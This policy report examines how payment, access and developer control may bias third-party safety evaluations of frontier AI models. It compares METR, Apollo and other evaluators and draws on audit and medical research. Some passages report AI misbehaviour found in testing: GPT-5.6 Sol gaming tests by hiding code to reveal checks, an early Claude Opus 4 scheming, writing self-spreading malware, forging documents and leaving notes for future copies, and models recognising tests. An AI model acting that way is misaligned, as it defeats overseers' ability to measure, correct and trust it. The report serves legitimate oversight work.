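Evaluators can drift towards a developer's point of view without noticing. Staff who spend months with a developer's engineers may come to like them, pick up their assumptions and read an ambiguous result as they would. Money can have a similar effect. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites medical studies in which financial incentives biased doctors who had said they were not biased. If evaluators are like those doctors, their sincere assurances that they feel no pressure are weak evidence that they are unbiased.

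### How honest evaluators can produce a biased record

Suppose that ten evaluators are willing to test a model, and each has a method that it sincerely thinks is best. Six of the methods would reveal a dangerous ability and four would miss it. A developer that picked three evaluators at random would get at least one warning 29 times out of 30. But a developer that had read their earlier work could pick three of the four whose methods would miss the problem. The public would then read three reassuring reports, all of them honest. (These numbers are invented.)

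A company can influence research by finding scientists whose existing methods tend to favour it and funding them. It does not need to corrupt anyone, and the methods do not have to be bad. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models how propagandists can mislead policymakers, calls this "industrial selection", a term from the researchers Holman and Bruner. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the same process in research on technology companies, where a firm can support earnest researchers whose views suit it and otherwise leave them alone.

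AI evaluators' methods can differ enough that a developer could influence a finding by choosing whom to hire. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Two evaluators could each adopt a different one of those counting rules in good faith, and a developer that wanted a modest estimate could hire the one whose rule gave the lower number.

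The effect can also build up over time. Evaluators that developers give access to gain experience, data and a reputation, which help them win the next engagement, while others fall behind. The developer can then quote the most favourable results in its system card. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* warns that a company can combine these two steps, first increasing the number of convenient results and then publicising them selectively.

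A developer can also choose when to commission a review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. A fixed schedule would reduce this problem but would also give the developer time to prepare.

The hope of repeat business is more likely to bias an evaluator when the developer can choose a different one next time. Kalkar and colleagues compare the current market for evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An agency that saw stricter rivals lose customers had a reason to relax its own standards. AI developers have only a few evaluators to choose from, but a developer that dislikes them all can often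 go without an outside evaluator.

### When softening a report pays

The hope of repeat business is the easiest of the four routes to put into numbers. Suppose an evaluator has found something alarming and is deciding whether to soften its report. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- *F* is the value of future fees from the developer.
- *A* is the value of future access to the developer's models and internal information.
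- *p* is the added chance that a harsh report ends the relationship.
- *q* is the chance that someone exposes the softening.
- *R* is the cost to the evaluator if that happens, mostly in lost reputation.

A harsh report adds a chance *p* that the evaluator loses both the fees (*F*) and the access (*A*), an average loss of *p*(*F* + *A*). A softened report brings an average loss of *qR*. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would therefore soften the report when *p*(*F* + *A*) > *qR*.

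The numbers here are invented to show how the formula works. If *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.1 and *R* is $6 million, softening has an expected cost of $0.6 million.

| Evaluator | *F* | *A* | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of softening | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, with large fees | $2m | $1m | $0.9m | $0.6m | Yes |
| Unpaid, with less valuable access | $0 | $1m | $0.3m | $0.6m | No |
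| Unpaid, with more valuable access | $0 | $3m | $0.9m | $0.6m | Yes |
| Paid, with small fees | $0.2m | $1m | $0.36m | $0.6m | No |

With these numbers, an evaluator gains by softening a finding whenever fees and access are together worth more than $2 million, which is *qR* divided by *p*. Refusing fees removes *F* but leaves *A*. This removes the incentive for an evaluator whose fees are worth $2 million and whose access is worth $1 million, but not for one whose access alone is worth $3 million. A cap on fees, such as FAR.AI's, can also remove the incentive if the capped fees and access are together worth less than $2 million.

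*F* is usually smaller than the price of the contracts, because an evaluator that loses a $2 million contract also saves the cost of doing the work and may be able to move its staff to another project. If it has no other project, it may have to lay them off, which brings the loss closer to the full price.

Reputation matters as much as money in this calculation. If exposure would cost an evaluator $20 million because its donors or clients pay for its honesty, the expected cost of softening a finding is $2 million, and none of the four evaluators in the table would do it. For a newcomer with $1 million to lose, the expected cost would be $0.1 million, and softening would pay in all four cases. A developer who wants a lenient evaluator might therefore do well to choose one with little reputation to protect.

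### Why access can replace money

*A*, the dollar value of access, is the most that an evaluator would give up to keep it. Evaluators can't sell access, but it could still be worth a lot to them because it lets them publish findings that nobody else can, which attracts donors, recruits and the attention of governments. If a developer ended the relationship, METR would also lose free tokens that it uses for its other research.

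Access is also harder to replace than a fee. If OpenAI stops paying an evaluator, a bank or a foundation could in principle pay instead, but only OpenAI can give the evaluator access to its unreleased models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have little power to bargain over access, because evaluations are voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away "without repercussion".

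Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't be operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Taken literally, this standard is difficult for an embedded team to meet. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive promised to give embedded evaluators desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessment teams. Even an evaluator with entirely separate finances could be unable to do this work without Anthropic's daily cooperation.

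Access may be a weaker source of pressure than money. An evaluator that loses access can usually still pay its staff. Expelling a critic could also embarrass the developer, especially after it has publicly promised to admit outsiders, so *p* may be small. METR (2026) published a review in May 2026 that found an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic still gave a METR team employee-like access five months later. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was by then under public and political pressure to let evaluators in, and a developer under less pressure might react differently.

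### What would make softening less attractive

Guaranteed access would lower *p*. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before an assessment begins, which makes it harder for the developer to restrict access after a worrying finding. If such guarantees cut *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, none of the evaluators in the table would gain by softening a finding. A long fixed contract has a similar effect for most of its term, but the evaluator has to think about renewal near the end.

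A legal duty to undergo evaluation offers only limited protection against this bias. Illinois will require annual audits, which guarantee access for some auditor, but an auditor who writes a harsh report one year could still be replaced the next.

Kalkar and colleagues would take that decision away from the developer, as Miles Brundage has also suggested. In their version, companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. This would address both selection and the hope of repeat business, if the developer also had to give the assigned evaluator adequate access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay instead, since an insurer loses money if a report understates the risk.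 But if the developer still decided who got access, having insurers pay would change only *F*.

Rotating evaluators makes both *F* and *A* smaller, because an evaluator who knows that another organisation will do the next review puts less future business at risk by writing a harsh report. Rotation also gives staff less time to grow close to the developer. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators to rotate.

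Replication would raise *q*, because a second team might notice that the first had played something down. If *q* rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected cost of softening would double to $1.2 million, which is more than a harsh report would cost any evaluator in the table. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of their fund for replication and barring both the funders and the original evaluator from vetoing it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

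Replication also depends on what other researchers are allowed to do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing, would reduce these risks for researchers who check an evaluator's claims about a released model.

A right to publish raises *q* by giving outsiders evidence to compare with the conclusions, but raises it less if the developer can redact that evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that this evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations,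 so even a second team with full access might struggle to tell whether a judgement had been softened or was only cautious.

### What the calculation leaves out

A greater risk of exposure will not deter people who unconsciously favour a partner, because they are not weighing costs and benefits. Replication can still catch their mistakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an embedded team's findings should be periodically reviewed by team members who work outside the developer. Disclosing the relationship may be less useful than it sounds. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* warns that experts who have admitted a conflict may feel freer to exaggerate, because the admission eases their conscience.

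The calculation also treats an evaluation organisation as a single decision-maker, although its staff have their own interests. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator named Andy who gets a job offer from the company he is assessing, at four times his salary. Andy worries that a critical report would cost him the job, so he writes a favourable one. He would be tempted to do this even if his employer had no fees at stake and placed no value on access. If someone exposed the bias after he had left, much of the damage would fall on his old employer. Cooling-off periods, which bar staff from joining a company for some time after they assess it, reduce this temptation and are used in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. They also make it harder to recruit evaluators, who would have to give up some of their best job prospects.

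Finally, an evaluator may gain from making a report too harsh. An alarming result can attract press coverage and please donors who already believe that AI is dangerous. Suppose an accurate report would be mild, and an exaggerated one would bring in an extra $1 million of donations. With the original numbers, exaggerating would cost an unpaid evaluator with $1 million of access an expected $0.3 million through damage to its relationship with the developer and $0.6 million through damage to its reputation. The evaluator would therefore expect a net gain of $0.1 million.

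The same exaggeration would cost the paid evaluator with large fees an expected $1.5 million, more than it would gain. Financial dependence on a developer can therefore discourage false alarms, but it does so by making all harsh reports more expensive, including accurate ones.

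## What studies and the testing record show about who pays

Researchers have studied whether payment changes experts' findings in pollution control, credit ratings, medicine and accounting. There is no similar study of AI evaluators. There are only a few dozen published evaluations, and they are hard to compare with one another.

### When the company under review pays

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have their pollution audited every year. Each plant traditionally chose a private auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made five changes:

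- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor, instead of the plant.
- The fee was the same for every plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most.

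The trial does not isolate the effect of payment. Under the new system, auditors could not lose a customer by reporting a violation, and they also knew that engineers might repeat their measurements. Either change alone might have produced most of the improvement. Every auditor in the trial was paid, so the results provide little evidence about unpaid evaluators.

When METR refuses a developer's money, it changes one feature of the old Gujarat system, the source of payment. The developer still decides whom to admit, and usually nobody repeats the measurements. So the Gujarat trial is better evidence for the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, which would both assign and pay evaluators, than for unpaid evaluation.

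The size of the effect in Gujarat may not carry over to AI evaluations either. Plants there often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Frontier AI evaluators, by contrast, often describe their tests in enough detail for other specialists to criticise them.

A study of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The rating agency S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

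When investors paid S&P, it gave bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was lower quality. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P had become more optimistic about companies in general.

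Still, the study covers only one agency's change of business model, and the change wasn't assigned at random. The comparison with Moody's accounts for events that affected both agencies equally, such as the recession of the mid-1970s, but not for anything else that changed inside S&P at the same time. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid it. An issuer that pays can also take its business elsewhere, so the study can't separate the effect of the fee from the effect of hoping for repeat business.

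### Bias without dishonesty

Medicine offers far more data. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. They report that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of other studies found that a product worked, for example, a 27% increase would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm.

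Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who received which treatment, so poor technique did not explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their results less well. A company can also influence a trial through choices that quality checks may miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's.

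An AI evaluation could have the same problem if the tests were sound but the developer had chosen the questions. But a drug company often designs the study it sponsors and may employ some of its authors, so such a study is closer to a developer's own tests in a system card than to an evaluation the developer hires Apollo Research to do. Drug companies may also prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed, in which case better products would explain some of the difference.

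*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment on bias in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the rest imagined that they worked for a different company doing business with it. Those who imagined being hired by the company under review were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules.

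In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied whether people working for a client know that they are shading their answers. Volunteers estimated the value of a company, some as auditors for its buyer and others as auditors for its seller. No company had hired them, so they had no real client to lose. They still leaned towards their client's side, even when the researchers rewarded them for accurate private estimates, which suggests that they believed their own biased figures.

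These experiments are also relevant to unpaid evaluators, because the researchers varied whose side a person was on, not how much they were paid. A METR researcher who thinks of Anthropic as a partner could be affected in the same way as an Apollo researcher who thinks of OpenAI as a client. The bias is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in many tests for misalignment. But an imaginary audit leaves out things that might restrain a real evaluator, such as colleagues who check the work and critics who read it.

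### GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by METR and Apollo

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The model's system card, which OpenAI released on 9 July, summarizes Apollo's evaluation. METR never charges for evaluations and Apollo generally does, so the two evaluations seem at first to offer a comparison of unpaid and paid work.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could the model fully automate AI research? | Does the model deceive, scheme or sabotage more than earlier models? |
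| Access | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, reports of internal incidents | Not described in OpenAI's summary |
| Main finding | It could not, and is not far beyond its rivals | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming |
| Main caveat | Cheating made the central measurement unreliable | The model may notice tests without saying so |
| Author of the detailed public account | METR, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
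| Fee | None, under METR's general policy | Not disclosed |

The two organisations asked different questions. METR focused on capabilities because it thinks limited ability, more than good alignment, keeps current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

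The measurement was still unreliable after METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating. METR then estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than a year. The tests also had too few hard tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer.

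Apollo looked for misbehaviour and compared GPT-5.6 Sol with three earlier OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's summary, the model's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, as a model might do to hide an ability. In 16% of samples, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It was completely wrong about the purpose of another test about 70% of the time.

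Both results were broadly reassuring. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that since OpenAI had caught and reported the cheating, it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Apollo's result might complicate this argument. A model that says less about being tested may be less aware of the test, or it may be just as aware but less open about it, in which case its good behaviour would be weaker evidence.

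On this question, METR, which refuses fees, made the more reassuring argument, while the evaluator that usually charges them produced the more awkward evidence. This is the opposite of what one would expect if payment simply made evaluators more lenient. However, it is only one case, and METR also warned that it would become more concerned if later models misbehaved less visibly.

Differences between tests can easily be mistaken for effects of payment. A third evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, is not known to charge developers. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in tests of cyberattack skills, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model. The institute's milder result probably reflects the different tasks, but if OpenAI had paid the institute, critics might have blamed the fee.

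OpenAI also summarized METR's report in the system card, and the summary gives some idea of what readers lose when the developer writes the only detailed account. OpenAI said plainly that the model had cheated unusually often and that METR did not trust the measurement. But it left out all three estimates and METR's warning about models that learn to evade monitoring, and it added its own suggestion that the cheating might reflect a model trained to be more persistent. Readers can compare that summary with METR's full report, but for Apollo's evaluation they have only OpenAI's few paragraphs and one sentence on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which lists its evaluations.

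The tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards came closer to a fair comparison. Four private organisations and the UK institute all looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave all of them similar access, including the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and live feedback on whether an attack had triggered the filters.

The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find more. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all the private organisations' findings before launch. It does not name the organisations there, or disclose how many universal jailbreaks they found or whether it paid them. Those details would at least have let readers compare how often each group broke the same safeguards.

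SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes another outside evaluation of the same model, this one on biology. SecureBio's scientists questioned a "railfree" version and also tested whether the model could carry out tasks such as evading DNA order screening. The model outperformed every model SecureBio had tested before on three of the group's four knowledge benchmarks. These results can't confirm or contradict what METR and Apollo found.

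### Harsh findings from both kinds of evaluator

The best-known harsh finding by an evaluator that charges developers came in May 2025, when Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 to the public or to its own staff because the model schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful. Apollo had seen it try to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

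Anthropic printed the advice in the model's system card. It explained that this version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it believed it had largely fixed. It released a later version. Apollo had also tested the model in extreme situations and acknowledged that the model's plots would probably not have worked in practice.

Apollo Research does not state a fee for this or any other evaluation on its list. If Anthropic did pay, the case shows that a paying client can receive extremely blunt advice and publish it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with more at stake for the client, because Anthropic still had time to fix an early version. The advice was therefore much less disruptive than a warning about a finished model just before launch would have been.

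Apollo's list could raise suspicion because some of the harshest findings on it concern companies other than OpenAI, which appears on it far more often than any other company. Besides its findings on Claude Opus 4, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. Its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much milder.

But Apollo has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI too. In 2024 it reported that o1 could scheme in a basic way and had done so. In February 2026 it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research and outperformed humans at it. OpenAI's recent models may also scheme less. Apollo's comparisons can't settle this, because it often judged the newer models against OpenAI's previous ones, and a finding of "no substantially higher risk" than those doesn't show how the newer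 models rank against Anthropic's or Meta's.

METR's harshest recent criticism has been of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had already raised its rating from "very low".

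METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

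METR took no fee for this review, but Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing. They say they made minor wording changes and improved some of the methodology after Anthropic commented, but changed no conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

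Two weeks later METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time after much wider access to Anthropic's internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. This was a different kind of criticism, since a company can be right that its models are safe for now and still miss the point at which its own policy calls for more caution.

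An evaluator's criticism can also lead to changes. After critically reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026, METR issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated.

A tally of these cases would not support either side, because the record would not show whether an evaluator had softened a report.

### Why the record cannot show an effect of payment

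To measure the effect of a fee, researchers would ideally have paid and unpaid evaluators test the same models for the same risks with the same access, and publish every result. It would also help to have a way to check who was right. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the pollution from the same chimney again. A second team can repeat a test for scheming, but if the model behaves well both times, nobody knows whether it is safe or has recognised the test.

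The record of evaluations might be large enough to reveal gross corruption, if the tests were comparable, but it is much too small to reveal a moderate bias. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports, and Apollo Research lists sixteen system-card evaluations up to July 2026. Suppose that unpaid evaluators reported a serious problem in 60% of comparable tests and paid evaluators in 45%. Researchers would need about 170 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If paid evaluators reported a problem in only 10% of tests, a gap about as large as the one in Gujarat, 13 tests of each kind would be enough.

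More tests by METR and Apollo would not solve the problem, because the two organisations differ in their staff, methods and views about which risks matter. Any of these could explain a difference in their findings. A convincing study would need many paid and many unpaid evaluators, or a few that changed their policy on fees, as S&P did.

METR and Apollo also rarely study the same thing, even in the same model. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4.5, but Apollo looked mostly for scheming while METR focused on what the models could do on their own. Recently they have also focused on different developers. According to METR's *Updates*, the group published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Six of the eight models that Apollo listed between November 2025 and July 2026 were OpenAI's.

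If METR's reports read as harsher than Apollo's, the cause could be the developer or the type of work. A reviewer of a risk report looks for gaps in an argument and will nearly always find some, whereas a test for scheming can find no scheming.

Access varies even between METR's own evaluations. For its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. The October review of Anthropic's risk report relied on a single document, while the November review drew on extensive internal data. An evaluator with more access will usually find more to criticise, or have better grounds for reassurance, whoever pays it.

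Sorting the evaluations into paid and unpaid is harder than it should be because testers don't always say whether they were paid. METR stated at the top of its Mythos 5.1 summary that it had worked under an "unpaid agreement". Its note on independence for GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the non-disclosure agreement but not payment, so readers had to know METR's general policy. For Apollo's evaluations, readers have to guess from its general practice of charging. Some guesses will be wrong, and each evaluation put in the wrong group makes the paid and unpaid groups look more alike than they are.

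Unpublished results could distort the comparison more seriously, because they may not be missing at random. If a fee made evaluators more willing to keep bad results private, the paid reports that were published would still look candid. Some gaps are visible, such as the redactions in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

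An evaluator may also decline to reach a conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 after early testing showed that the model often recognised it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo had found no egregious misalignment but did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. A researcher counting favourable and unfavourable reports would have to decide how to classify this one. Declining might be a sign of integrity, since Apollo could have offered a reassuring result it didn't believe in, but it also left the public with less information about the model.

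An experiment like the one on accountants would avoid many of these difficulties. Researchers could give evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts of a model's behaviour, tell half the evaluators that the developer was their client and the other half that a foundation had hired them, and compare how many transcripts each group judged to show deception. They could tell a third group that it was unpaid but needed the developer's permission to see the next model, which would test the effect of access separately from that of money.

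## Who sets scope, deadlines and publication terms

The developer makes most of the decisions in a pre-release evaluation, whether or not it pays the evaluator. It picks the model version and the dates, decides what the evaluator may see, and writes the system card. The evaluator usually picks its own methods and can turn down terms. Payment has the most effect on which tests are run, because a paying client can order the ones it wants.

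| Step | Who usually decides | Does a fee change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | No |
| Risks to test | Developer, by choosing whom to invite; the evaluator chooses its methods | Sometimes, since a client can order a particular test |
| Access and information | Developer | No clear sign that it does |
| Number of days | Developer, working back from the release date | No, though it can pay for more staff |
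| Review of the draft | Developer, within limits set by the agreement | Not by itself |
| System card | Developer | No |

### Model version, risks and access

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators may not test the version that is released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had given outside testers of o3 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but their findings may no longer apply by launch. For example, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic later changed.

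Developers influence which risks are examined mainly by choosing who evaluates the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers engage outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. In open-ended assessments, the outsiders use their own methods. For o3, METR tested how well the model could act on its own, Apollo looked for scheming, and Pattern Labs tested cyberattack skills. If OpenAI had not invited Apollo, METR's findings would have been just as accurate, but readers might have had no outside evidence about scheming.

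OpenAI also makes requests about methods. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone testing the capabilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also sends evaluators advice on getting the strongest performance out of a model. OpenAI's reason is that a score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it, so evaluators would have underestimated the model without that feature.

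These requests tend to make a model look more dangerous, so they are unlikely to be attempts to soften findings. They also make the model look more capable, which may suit a company selling it. The developer has a more direct influence when it supplies the test material. The UK AI Security Institute devised its own attack to test GPT-5.5's safeguards, but OpenAI provided the malicious requests that the attack was supposed to get the model to answer.

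A fee can change the scope of an evaluation. Google commissioned Epoch AI to test mathematical ability, and Irregular tested GPT-5's offensive cyber skills at OpenAI's request. METR, which has its own funding, chose to focus on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. But an unpaid evaluator can only act on its priorities if the developer gives it the access it needs.

There is no clear sign that evaluators who charge developers get better or worse access than those who don't. METR and Apollo have both used the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, although METR refuses fees and Apollo usually charges them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", which leaves the developer to judge what is necessary. An outsider may not know enough about a company's internal records to ask for the right ones. Even a public promise may not guarantee access.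 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's pilots with embedded evaluators fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

Less obvious restrictions can also affect a result. OpenAI told the Institute that it gave evaluators higher usage limits than the public but still capped their use, while Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer, reported no limits. A cap could hide a dangerous ability, because models often do better when they can work for longer. In one set of cyberattack exercises, the UK institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget.

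The Institute also asked whether developers keep records of what evaluators type. Evaluators may want to keep their questions secret so they can reuse them on later models. OpenAI offers to retain no data if an evaluator requests this and it is technically feasible, but sometimes it isn't feasible before release. Zhipu said it would ask evaluators for permission.

### How many days evaluators get

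*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists access times from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the results by hand. Many evaluations are missing because nobody disclosed how long they took.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
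| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card, "three weeks" in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
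| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than the 12 days between its first access and the launch |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks, which fits the figures for o3. Zhipu reported more than three weeks but also wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with evaluators, so it may have been describing a plan. xAI had commissioned no outside tests and skipped the question.

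The most direct comparison between an evaluator that usually charges and one that is not known to is on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week to test. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". The times in the table vary more with the developer than with whether the evaluator usually charges. OpenAI gave METR two weeks or more for each of its three releases from April to November 2025, while evaluators of Anthropic's models usually had about a week or less. Anthropic has since allowed more time, giving METR ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1.

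All of these times are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The AEF-1 standard also describes 20 business days as often necessary for a substantially new system. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest, with 17 business days between receiving the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivering preliminary results on 1 August, counting both dates. OpenAI released the model six days later.

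The release date usually sets the testers' deadline because the final version of a model is ready only shortly before launch, when the developer also publishes the system card. Later results can't affect the decision to release or the card. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received a checkpoint on 4 November 2025, had preliminary findings ten days later and published its report on 19 November. To give testers another two weeks, the developer would have to delay its product while rivals kept selling theirs.

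In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention two further drawbacks of a longer evaluation. The developer's staff have to supervise it, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test something quite different from the final product. Starting early and repeating the most important tests on the final version partly solves the second problem.

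A fee has little effect on any of this. OpenAI could double an evaluator's fee and still launch on the same day. The evaluator could use the money to hire more people and run more tests at once, but it couldn't design a follow-up experiment before seeing the first results. An unpaid evaluator can't postpone a launch either. Both paid and unpaid evaluators can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

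According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it can also make them overestimate one. Deeper access can save some time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer need fewer samples to estimate how often it will give a dangerous one. Extra documents help less, because evaluators may not have time to read them.

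Evaluators can also keep working after the launch, but they then lose the chance to influence the release and often lose their special access. They can also assess the company at regular intervals instead of assessing each model before its release. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* this way.

### Who approves what the public reads

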